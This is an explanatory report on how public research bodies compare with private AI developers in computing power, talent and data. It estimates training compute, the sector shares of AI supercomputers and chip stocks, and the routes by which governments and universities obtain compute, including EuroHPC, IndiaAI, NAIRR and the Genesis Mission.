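# How public research bodies build AI systems compared with private developers in compute, talent and data

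## Public and private AI developers, and what building a model takes

Two main kinds of organisation build artificial intelligence (AI) models. Private developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, that train models with their investors' money or their own. Public research bodies are universities, national laboratories, public supercomputing centres and publicly funded consortia that do AI research or build AI systems. Both use the same basic methods, but they differ mostly in how much computing power they can get, whom they can hire and what data they may use.

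Universities led in releasing machine learning models until 2014, and companies have led since. Developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international panel of experts. Governments still pay for models of their own. Sitaraman and Parek (2025), in *The Global Rise of Public AI*, attribute this partly to work that companies neglect because it is unprofitable, and partly to a growing reluctance to depend on large foreign firms.

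### Organisations between public and private

Like a public laboratory, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, gives away models together with their data and code. But no government directs it, and some of its money comes from companies. In November 2026 Google gave it about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to develop one of Google's weather models into an open-source climate tool (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*). Scholars disagree on whether such a body is public. Sitaraman and Parek reserve the term "public AI" for government efforts and exclude open-source projects without government backing. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position: If open source is to win, it must go public*, include nonprofits among the institutions that answer to the public. Ai2's results are good evidence of what an open, non-commercial team can build, but weaker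 evidence of what a team can build with public-sector salaries and purchasing rules.

State-backed organisations in the Gulf and China also make it harder to separate public developers from private ones. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which built the Falcon language models, grew out of the national research council, and its funding makes it a public research body. G42, also Emirati, is formally private, but the country's national security adviser chairs it and a state investment fund owns a stake. In China, institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory depend on state support, while national and local governments also provide venture capital to AI start-ups and hold shares in them.

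Some companies train models on public machines. Japan's national AI supercomputer, ABCI, accepts commercial users, and the European Union's "AI Factories" offer computing time to start-ups as well as researchers. A company that uses this time is still a private developer, but one with a public subsidy. Joint projects are harder to classify. BigScience, a research collaboration led by the company Hugging Face, trained the language model BLOOM on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, so the machine was public but the collaboration chose what to train on it. In most mixed cases, it helps to consider separately who pays for the work and who makes the decisions.

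### Four approaches to public AI

Sitaraman and Parek of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator examined programmes in countries from India to Canada and found four approaches that differ in how much the state does itself.

In outsourced provision, the government obtains computing power or models from companies. The main example is the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource in the United States, which gives researchers access to resources that firms have mostly donated. Amazon's cloud division provides computing time, for instance, and OpenAI and Anthropic provide access to models. Outsourcing is the quickest route because the equipment already exists, but it leaves the government dependent on its suppliers and with little knowledge of how the systems work.

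Networked collaboration relies on existing universities, institutes and nonprofits. In New York State's Empire AI, for example, the state provides money, scientists at the partner universities guide the technical choices, and the computing centre is in Buffalo, where hydropower is plentiful. Such a network is fairly easy to start and can take up research with no clear path to profit. However, it needs large sums over many years to compete with companies for staff and machines, and political support may not last that long.

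Under state-corporate fusion, the state works through firms that it owns or steers, as in China and the United Arab Emirates. These firms can recruit abroad and make deals with foreign companies more freely than a ministry can. A government that does not own or steer large companies can hardly use this approach. Outsiders also struggle to tell public benefit from private gain.

Public options are resources that a government builds and runs itself, alongside what the market offers. ABCI is a public option for computing. For models, Sitaraman and Parek name Falcon and the American research assistant AuroraGPT. This approach builds the most skill inside the state and requires sustained spending on staff and equipment.

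A country can use several approaches, and the classification places the Emirates under two. Sitaraman and Parek base their judgements about advantages and drawbacks on case studies and argument. They did not measure whether one approach yields better models per dollar than another. The classification is most useful for seeing what a public body controls when a project begins. A laboratory with donated cloud credits can lose them when the donor's priorities change, while one with its own machine has to staff and maintain it.

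### The stages of building a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The network is a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights.

To build a model, developers and data workers first gather text, remove duplicates and harmful material, and convert the rest to a standard form. This stage takes many hours of human labour but comparatively little computing. Leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens of text, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*.

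In the next stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next token in a passage, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make similar errors less likely. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. Pretraining takes more data and computing power than any other stage of training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a leading run uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. It also requires engineers who can keep a program running across all those chips, which few people have done.

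Post-training makes the base model useful. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains further on chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, it produces answers and receives a reward for the better ones. People judge the answers, or a program checks them if the task has a verifiable solution, as in mathematics. Post-training needs moderate computing and a great deal of labour, although artificial training data now replaces some of the human work. Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can reduce the cost further. Private developers have a particular advantage in data here, because a popular product generates a stream of user feedback. Tan and colleagues note that this feedback usually stays inside the company that collects it.

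Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets its specification, then combine it with other software, such as filters for harmful requests, before release. Testing requires question sets the model has not already seen, people who can judge the answers, and computing time to run the model.

Running the trained model to answer users is called inference. Each answer costs little, but the total cost rises with the number of users and continues for as long as the service runs. Reasoning models cost more per question because they write out intermediate steps before answering. Since early 2025, a growing share of capability gains has come from post-training and from extra computing during inference. A public body that budgets only for pretraining therefore leaves out much of what makes current models good.

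### Measuring the computing work

Researchers measure a training run in operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. A simple rule gives a good estimate for most language models:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the research organisation's database of AI models, explains the six in the formula for training compute. To process one token, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. If the developer goes through the same text several times, each pass counts. For "mixture of experts" models, which send each token through only part of the network, the formula includes only the active parameters. Inference needs just the first step, about two operations per parameter for each token.

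Suppose a university wants to train a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹², or 6 × 10²² operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak. Chips in large training runs typically reach 30 to 50 percent of their peak because they spend time waiting for memory and for one another. At 40 percent, the job takes 150 million seconds of chip time, or about 42,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour). With 100 H100s, the university would finish in about 17 days.

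Now suppose its chips are older and half as fast. It would need 200 of them, or 100 H100-equivalents, to match the 100 H100s. The run would still last 17 days but would use 83,000 GPU-hours. GPU-hours on different machines are therefore comparable only when the type of chip is known, a problem that H100-equivalents avoid.

The invented model is small by commercial standards. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* put OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, more than 600 times as many as the invented model. Such figures are often outside estimates, because companies have stopped publishing the details. Epoch AI works backwards from chips and training time, or from test scores, and attaches a margin of error to its estimates. Its "confident" estimates may be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and its "speculative" ones, including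 GPT-4's, by a factor of about thirty. Comparisons between a documented public run and an undocumented private one can therefore support a claim like "a hundred times larger" but rarely a more precise one. They also tend to understate how much compute private developers use, because the usual figures cover only the final training run and omit the many trial runs before it.

A model's capability also depends on algorithmic efficiency, not just on the number of computing operations. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little computing work a given level of capability requires, and better methods and data improve it. Ai2's Olmo 3.1 Think, with 32 billion parameters, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Stanford HAI credits this result to careful selection and cleaning of the training data. Although the result covers only some benchmarks, it shows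 why a smaller computing budget need not mean a proportionally weaker model.

### Open-weight and fully open models

Public bodies often start from a model that someone else has released, and the contents of the release determine what they can do with it. An open-weight model comes with its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or adapt it, but its training data and code may remain secret. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and recipe, so another laboratory can in principle repeat the whole process or trace a fault to its origin.

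In everyday use, "open source AI" mostly refers to open-weight models. The definition that accompanies the Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found none with the data recipe that the definition requires. Licences can also add limits. Tan and colleagues note that the licence for Meta's Llama models restricts some uses and allows Meta to revoke permission.

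Full openness is more common among public bodies and nonprofits, which have less to lose if a competitor copies their models. The Swiss consortium behind Apertus published its weights, data and training code. Ai2 did the same for a research agent with 4 billion parameters, announced in December 2026 in *Introducing DR Tulu 2*. Such openness is rare among prominent models. Of the 95 that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, developers released 80 without training code and only four with open-source training code.

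### Industry's share of notable models

The usual measure of who leads the field is a count of AI models by the kind of organisation that made them. Stanford HAI produces this count from Epoch AI's database. Industry's share was 60 percent in 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025 Policy Highlights*, and has exceeded 90 percent since.

| Makers of notable models | 2024 (2025 edition) | 2025 (2026 edition) |
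|---|---|---|
| Industry | 55 | 87 |
| Industry with academia | 5 | 5 |
| Industry with government | 1 | not listed |
| Academia | 0 | 1 |
| Other | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 61 | 95 |
| Industry's share | 90.2% | 91.6% |

The totals cannot be used to measure growth from one year to the next, because Epoch AI keeps adding older models. In the 2026 edition, a chart of how developers released their models included 98 from 2024, and the updated data show slightly fewer for 2025.

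Whether a model is "notable" is partly a matter of judgement. Under the criteria in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model qualifies if it has state-of-the-art performance, more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, a high training cost, or historical significance. Staff may also add a model that they consider equally important. To count as high, the training cost must exceed $1 million or 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater.

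Two of these tests, cost and users, favour companies almost by definition. The citation test favours universities, but a paper may need years to collect 5,000 citations, and this delay may partly explain the steep rise after 2023. Stanford HAI warned against reading the zero for academia in 2024 as proof that universities had produced nothing notable. Even so, industry's lead is far too wide for the choice of criteria to explain, and it is widest among the models with the largest training runs. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) labels a model "frontier" if it was among the top ten in training computation when it was released. More generally, the term refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given date.

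Universities also contributed to more models in 2025 than the single one listed as academic. In Stanford HAI's tally by organisation, which counts joint work for each partner, Tsinghua University has four notable models for that year and the University of Illinois has three. Most of these must be collaborations with companies, which may give university researchers access to computing power that their own institution could not have provided.

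## How large the gap in computing power is

Companies own roughly nine times as much AI computing power as governments and universities. At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone had about 160 times as much as Switzerland's national supercomputer. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took at most 16 times as many operations to train as the largest Swiss language model. These figures differ so much because the first covers what each sector owns, the second covers everything one developer can use, and the third covers the training of a single finished model. The gap is different again for individual researchers, who often work with a handful of chips.

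### Ownership of AI supercomputers

In 2019 the fastest known AI machine was Summit, a US government supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with 27,648 Nvidia chips. By March 2025 it was Colossus, which belongs to the company xAI and had 200,000 newer chips. The hardware for Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion, compared with about $200 million for Summit in 2025 prices.

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) documented this shift in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They searched company announcements, supercomputer rankings and Epoch AI's database of models, and found about 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. They included a system if it used AI chips and had at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading system at the time.

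Epoch AI uses this dataset to calculate how much computing power each sector owns, adding up the peak performance of 427 systems whose sector, launch date and speed are known. The private share rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in May 2025, when governments and universities held 9 percent. The remaining 11 percent belonged to mixed projects, which either involved both public and private organisations or were private but received at least a quarter of their funding from a government.

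Public computing power grew 1.8-fold a year, or about 40-fold over the whole period, while private computing power grew 2.7-fold a year, or more than 500-fold.

These growth rates fit the shares once the mixed projects are counted. Suppose private owners began 2019 with 40 units of computing power and public owners with 60. After six years and four months at the stated rates, private owners would hold 90 percent of the two groups' combined total, a ratio of nine to one. Their actual share was 80 percent because the mixed projects, which had almost no share in 2019, held 11 percent by 2025. That left public owners with 9 percent, so the ratio of private to public was still almost nine to one.

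Pilz and colleagues give slightly different growth rates, 2.7 times a year for companies and 1.9 times for the public sector, because they measured the fastest systems in each sector rather than totals. At those rates, the gap between the best company machines and the best public ones doubles about every two years. In March 2025, the largest known public system, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 22 percent of the performance of Colossus.

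The dataset's main weakness is that it covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing power, so one large addition can noticeably shift the shares. Allowing for error, Epoch AI puts the private share between 69 and 87 percent and the public share between 5 and 16 percent. Governments also announce their machines more readily than companies do, so the true public share is probably smaller than the estimate.

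A second dataset, which Epoch AI builds from chip purchases, shows that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. All other companies, governments and universities shared the remaining 29 percent.

The computing power an institution owns is only a rough guide to how much it uses for AI. A university can also rent a company's chips through a cloud service. Public supercomputers such as Summit serve many scientific fields, so an AI project gets only part of their capacity.

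### The world's stock of AI chips

Chip sales give a more complete total than a list of known machines. By the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Buyers need time to install new chips, so perhaps 12 to 16 million were running.

Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power used less than half of the total in operation. The five are OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta. The rest of the computing power probably went to smaller developers, to models for images, biology and robotics, and to the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

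Alps, the Swiss national supercomputer, has 10,752 chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. This is about 0.05 percent of the 20 million.

| Organisation | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Multiple of Alps |
|---|---|---|
| Google, all uses | about 5 million | 465 |
| Meta, all uses | about 2.3 million | 215 |
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million | 160 |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | at least 90 |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | 55 to 65 |
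| Alps | 10,752 | 1 |

The estimates vary in quality. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI used the power needs of Nvidia's hardware to convert this into a number of chips. The figure for Anthropic is based partly on a memo by its competitor OpenAI. The figures for Google and Meta cover all the chips each company owned, including those not yet installed, and Epoch AI guesses that each company's AI laboratory used roughly half of its chips. The unit also adds some error, because it converts chips by their peak speed in low-precision arithmetic, while their usefulness depends on the task.

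Combining the two kinds of data gives a rough estimate of what the whole public sector owns. If governments and universities held 9 percent of the world's stock, as they did in the sample of supercomputers, they would have about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, about as much as OpenAI uses. The true number is probably lower, since the sample overstates the public share and private owners have been buying faster. No single public project could use more than a small part of this computing power, because it is spread over many machines in many countries. In the sample of March 2025, all the systems in the European Union, public and private, came to about 50,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of Colossus.

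A public machine's share of the world's AI computing power also shrinks every year after its installation. The world total tripled in 2025, so a centre that bought nothing that year lost two thirds of its share. OpenAI's capacity roughly quadrupled, from about 400,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million. Several governments plan much larger machines, but they would have to expand their capacity at a similar pace to keep their present share.

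### Single training runs

Public bodies come much closer to private developers in the amount of computation used to train a finished model. The larger version of the Swiss model Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which works out to about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new performance records. That limit is about 16 times the Swiss figure. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) summarises the disclosure.

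The next table adds two OpenAI models and shows how long each run would take on Alps if the project had the entire machine and the chips reached 40 percent of their peak speed.

| Model | Training operations | Multiple of Apertus | Time on all of Alps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1 | 17 days |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵, estimate | 6 | 100 days |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 10²⁶ | under 16 | under 9 months |
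| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 9.4 × 10²⁶, estimate | 150 | 7 years |

Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is the highest in Epoch AI's database. It also found that training computation for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, computation grows by a factor of 16 in just under two years and by a factor of 150 in almost three and a half.

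Kaplan's figure covers "most Claude models", which includes small and cheap ones. Vladimir Nesov pointed this out on the forum LessWrong, in a discussion opened by *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), and noted that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10²⁶ operations. The factor of 16 therefore describes a typical Claude model and may not apply to the strongest one.

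Nesov had estimated that the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, but lowered the estimate after the disclosure. About half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, and many of these are the newest leading models. The comparison with Claude is therefore more reliable than the one with GPT-6 Astra, although outsiders can't easily check a company's statement about its own models.

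Even so, Kaplan's disclosure is good news for public bodies. It implies that much of the recent progress came from better methods, not only larger machines. A national centre the size of Alps could in principle do a training run as large as those behind most Claude models of 2026 if it turned away all other users for up to nine months, but it would still need the methods that made those runs so productive.

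### Final runs and total computing power

A training run of 10²⁶ operations is small for Anthropic. With a million H100-equivalents running at 40 percent of their peak speed, the company could finish it in about three days if all the chips could work on it together. Pilz and colleagues found a similar pattern from 2019 to 2025, when the largest company supercomputers had about ten times the performance that the largest final training runs required.

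Spending leads to a similar conclusion. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million GPU-hours on H100s, or roughly $200 million at an assumed price of $3 per hour. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The run would cost about 2 percent of what Anthropic spent that quarter.

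Part of the remainder pays for experiments. Researchers have to try many ideas to find the few that work, and each trial needs computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

Under this formula, a laboratory with the same research labour but one hundredth of the computing power would progress at about one eighth of the speed. The exponents come from a model by another forum writer, Ryan Greenblatt, and nobody has tested them on public laboratories. But the formula shows why a public body that can carry out one large training run may still fall behind. A developer with more capacity can test ideas before its final run, while a public team with a fixed allocation may have to settle on a training method after only a few trials.

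Reinforcement learning also needs computing power, and it can make a model much more capable without any change to its pretraining. Radar Digital cites Kaplan's data showing that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its reasoning model o3, yet scored 137, while o3 scored 149. These scores come from different test set-ups, so small differences mean little.

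The limit of 10²⁶ operations includes each model's reinforcement learning, according to an Anthropic employee cited by backslashN. The Swiss figure covers only pretraining, so for most Claude models the gap in pretraining alone may be smaller than 16-fold. Beyond the final run, a company also needs computing power for experiments to develop its reinforcement learning methods.

Inference takes another large part of the computing power. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents cover research, training and inference, but not the chips that Microsoft uses to offer OpenAI's models to its own cloud customers, which might add about 25 percent.

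A public body with few users needs little computing power to serve them, so the gap in total computing power overstates its disadvantage in research. The gap in final training runs understates that disadvantage because it leaves out experiments. The research gap between a centre like Alps and Anthropic may lie between the 16-fold difference in final runs and the 90-fold difference in total capacity. It is wider for any one Swiss project, which has to share Alps with other sciences.

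### Computing power for individual researchers

Most published AI research uses far less computing power than a national supercomputer offers. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined papers about foundation models, which are large models that others can adapt to many tasks. It found 5,889 such papers among the 34,828 that eight leading conferences accepted from 2022 to 2024. The researchers used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to extract chip details from each paper. They also surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers, because many papers do not mention their hardware.

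The typical accepted paper used four AI chips. The mean was 46 because a few projects used far more. Most projects used between one and eight chips, and that range hardly changed over the three years. OpenAI's capacity, by contrast, grew from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later.

In the survey, the median project lasted 123 days. The most common chip was Nvidia's A100, which has about a third of the peak speed of an H100. Four A100s running nonstop for 123 days at 40 percent of their peak speed would perform about 5 × 10²¹ operations. Pretraining Apertus took about 1,200 times as many. That ratio is much larger than the one between Apertus and most Claude models, so for many university researchers the first obstacle is getting any time on a machine like Alps.

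Academic papers outnumbered industrial ones by 4,851 to 1,425, and the number of chips per paper did not differ significantly. This similarity does not contradict the other measures, because companies seldom publish the training runs behind their products. Companies also dominated the upper end when Hao and colleagues measured hardware speed instead of counting chips.

Papers that used more computing power tended to receive more citations, but the correlation was modest for the number of chips and stronger for their total speed. At ICLR, the only one of the eight conferences that publishes its rejected papers, rejected papers had used fewer chips on average than accepted ones, though the two groups overlapped heavily. Hao and colleagues caution that well-equipped institutions also tend to have stronger reputations and networks, so the study cannot establish that extra chips lead to acceptance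 or citations.

The hardware data are also incomplete, as only about 17 percent of the papers gave a chip count. The researchers could compare the published count with the author's answer for 140 papers, and 46 percent of those authors reported more chips than their paper did. Some said they had left experiments out of the final version.

A study of papers also misses projects that researchers never began because they lacked chips. Only 13 percent of the papers dealt with pretraining, where projects used significantly more chips, while 49 percent dealt with inference. Hao and colleagues did not ask whether researchers chose these subjects out of interest or because they lacked the computing power for anything larger.

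## How public bodies obtain computing power

A public research body can buy a machine, apply for time on a national one, rent chips from a cloud company, accept donated credits from companies, or sign up in advance as a customer of a computing centre that private investors build. These routes differ in price, how long a project waits, who sets the rules and how large a single job can be.

The 10-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would need about 42,000 GPU-hours on H100s, which would cost about $126,000 at a cloud price of $3 per GPU-hour. Pretraining Apertus at the same efficiency would take about 4.4 million GPU-hours and cost about $13 million. Researchers with time on a national machine usually pay nothing, because taxpayers have already bought the machine.

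| Route | Cost to the public body | Typical wait | Control | Largest job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own machine | Hundreds of millions for a large one, plus power and staff | Two years or more | Owner sets all the rules | The whole machine |
| Time on a national machine | Usually free to the project | Days for small requests, months for large ones | Centre sets limits and priorities | The award, usually in short sessions |
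| Cloud rental | About $3 per H100-hour | Minutes for a few chips, much longer for thousands | Free choice of project, none over price | Whatever the budget and supplier allow |
| Donated credits | Free until they run out | Depends on the donor | Donor chooses the services on offer | The value of the credits |
| Guaranteed purchase | A commitment years ahead | Until the centre opens | Contract sets the public share | The public share of one site |

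### Owning a machine

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) is an example of what it costs to own computing power. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts about public computing programmes, classes the AIRR as direct provision built for AI. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, became fully operational in July 2025, about two years after the government chose the site. It cost £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. A smaller machine in Cambridge, Dawn, opened with about 1,000 Intel chips. Together they had well under two thirds as many chips as Alps.

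Isambard-AI cost about £41,000 per chip. If each chip lasts five years and is in use 80 percent of the time, the purchase price comes to about £1.20 ($1.60) per GPU-hour. Electricity and staff add to that, but the total may still be lower than the cloud price. At 40 percent use, the purchase price alone exceeds $3 per GPU-hour. Owning a machine therefore saves money only if the owner can keep it busy, which few research projects can do alone.

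A public body that owns its computers also has to keep buying more to keep pace with the rest of the world. The British government's plan of January 2025 called for the AI Research Resource (AIRR) to grow at least twentyfold by 2030. The world's stock of AI chips will grow that much in under three years if it keeps tripling every year.

Davies and Vipra warn that the owner of a general-purpose supercomputer may spend too little on each type of hardware, because the machine has to serve climate models and physics simulations as well as AI. They say a machine built for AI avoids this problem but may strengthen companies that already dominate the market, unless the government also acts to increase competition.

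### Applying for time on a national machine

Idle chips cost almost as much as busy ones, so public centres share their machines among many projects. A research team applies during a call for proposals. Its application describes the scientific question, the software and the GPU-hours it needs, and often includes test runs showing that the program runs efficiently on many chips. Engineers at the centre check the technical claims, and scientists rank the proposals. A successful team receives an allocation of GPU-hours that expires, often after a year.

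Large requests for computing time take longer than small ones. In Europe, the main provider is the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the European Union and participating countries buy supercomputers together. Its fast track gives companies up to 50,000 GPU-hours and usually decides within days. That would be enough for the 10-billion-parameter model, but Apertus would need almost 90 such awards. In the United States, INCITE, which allocates large amounts of time on the Department of Energy's most powerful machines, closes its annual call in June for projects that start the following January.

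A team with an award still has to queue for chips. It submits each job to a program called a scheduler, which starts the job when enough chips are free. Most centres limit how long a job may run, commonly to 24 hours. A longer training run has to save its progress, stop and rejoin the queue.

These rules suit small jobs. A team that wants to compare 200 versions of a small model can submit 200 jobs, each using eight chips for a few hours, and the scheduler can fit them into gaps between other people's work. If one fails, the team loses little. Most academic projects in the survey by Hao and colleagues used one to eight chips, so this system serves the typical researcher fairly well.

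To start a single large job, the scheduler has to hold chips idle as other jobs finish, until enough are free. Suppose a machine has 10,000 chips, and the jobs on it will end at evenly spaced times over the next 24 hours. If someone needs the whole machine at once, the average chip stands idle for 12 hours. This wastes 120,000 GPU-hours in total, almost three times what the 10-billion-parameter model needs. Schedulers reduce the loss by running short jobs on the idle chips, but centres still have good reason to allow very large jobs only rarely.

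Long runs also lose time between sessions. Training a model the size of Apertus on 1,000 chips would take 183 days of computing. If the project waited 12 hours in the queue after every 24-hour session, training would take about nine months, most of a one-year award. A private developer with its own machine can leave the run going. A public project of this size therefore needs a special agreement with the centre to reserve chips.

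Companies compete with public bodies for some supercomputer time. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) counts 12 supercomputers that researchers, industry and the public sector can all apply to use. It also counts 19 "AI factories", which combine computing power with technical help, and 13 smaller "antennas". Start-ups and small companies get this help free. Larger companies have also received time on public machines, including OVHcloud, a French company that itself sells cloud computing.

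### Renting chips from a cloud company

Renting cloud computers avoids both the application and the shared queue. A laboratory can start a small job within minutes and run it for as long as it can pay. Thousands of connected chips are harder to get at short notice, because suppliers commit much of their capacity to large customers under long contracts.

A government can make rental cheaper by paying part of the bill. India does this on a large scale through the IndiaAI Mission. Private cloud companies own the chips, and the government subsidises the researchers, start-ups and public bodies that use them. By late 2025 the programme offered about 38,000 chips at an average of ₹65 (roughly 75 US cents) per chip per hour. At that rate the 10-billion-parameter model would cost a little over $30,000.

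The Indian programme offers more than three times as many chips as Alps, but the types vary and several companies supply them from separate data centres, so no single training run could use them all. Such subsidies can also end up supporting companies that already dominate the market, as Davies and Vipra point out, and they leave the country just as dependent on foreign chips.

### Donated computing in the United States

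The US National Science Foundation launched the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. Most of its resources are donated, and its partners include Nvidia and Microsoft. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but the foundation is turning it into a permanent programme, according to GovExec (2026).

In September 2026 the foundation announced a five-year, $35 million award for a NAIRR operations centre at the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) lists the centre's tasks, which include providing a single national portal, training and user support, and coordinating the providers. This work should make computing power easier to find and use, but the partners still have to supply the chips. The pilot connected about 900 research teams and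 educators with AI resources in two and a half years.

The Genesis Mission is much larger. President Trump launched it in November 2025 to double the productivity of American science within a decade using AI. The Department of Energy, which has 17 national laboratories, leads it. The sums that officials have announced include data, access to laboratories and company credits as well as cash for researchers.

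| Announcement | Amount | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department awards, December 2025 | $320 million | Cash, largely for national laboratories |
| Energy Department awards, July 2026 | More than $250 million | Cash for research projects |
| Federal commitments, July 2026 | More than $5 billion | Awards, future funding calls, data and facilities from more than 15 agencies |
| Partner commitments, July 2026 | More than $800 million | Credits, access to models, expertise and some direct funding |
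| Company commitments, October 2026 | $2.4 billion | AI tools and computing credits |

Some of these amounts may overlap, so they should not be added together. Google, for example, pledged $40 million in July and appears in the October list with $150 million.

#### Cash for research projects

In July 2026 the Department of Energy selected 278 Genesis Mission projects from more than 5,000 applications (The Next Web, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits 4 (Department of Energy, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects*, 2026). By October the first year's total had reached 297 projects.

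The call for the July projects offered $293 million, or about $1 million per project. The typical award is probably smaller, since one nuclear energy project is worth $60 million over three years. On the cloud, $1 million would buy a team about 330,000 GPU-hours, which is plenty for the 10-billion-parameter model but only about 8 percent of what Apertus needed. The teams also get access to national supercomputers and to companies' models through a shared platform, so they don't have to spend their grants on chips.

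The think tank IFP found that most of the Genesis awards come out of the department's regular budget, including funds that had supported earlier research. Legislation added $150 million for civilian work on AI for science and $115 million for the agency responsible for nuclear weapons. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Zhang (2026) writes that Darío Gil, who directs the mission, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it. The two accounts may differ partly over what counts as diversion, since a project can continue under a new name while the department's total budget stays the same.

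The more than $5 billion announced for the Genesis Mission covers much more than computing power. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes contributions from many agencies, such as health records for disease research and data from space telescopes. The Defense Department accounts for a large share. According to the American Institute of Physics, it was on track to commit more than $200 million in the 2026 fiscal year and more than $1.3 billion later.

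#### Credits from companies

The $2.4 billion in the October announcement comes from 11 companies. IANS's *Trump unveils $6 billion US science push* (2026) reported pledges of $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD, $200 million from OpenAI, and $150 million each from Anthropic and Google. If the full $2.4 billion were spent on cloud time at $3 per GPU-hour, it would buy 800 million GPU-hours, enough to run about 91,000 H100s for a year or complete 11 training runs of 10²⁶ operations each.

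The amount that goes to computing power is certainly smaller than the total pledged, since the pledges also cover software and other tools. Of the $60 million Microsoft contributed in July, for example, $40 million was for cloud and AI credits over three years and $20 million was for engineering and other support (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). The credits come to about $13 million a year, which is roughly what Apertus cost.

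A computing credit is worth less to a laboratory than the same amount in cash, because it cannot pay a salary or buy a machine, and the donor sets the price of the computing it buys. A company that charges its full list price can make a large pledge at a modest cost. A credit also does not guarantee that chips will be available. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *英伟达、AMD、OpenAI等巨头承诺24亿美元，特朗普政府借AI推动联邦科研* (2026), noted that cloud capacity was already short and that nobody had explained how the companies would reserve any of it for scientists.

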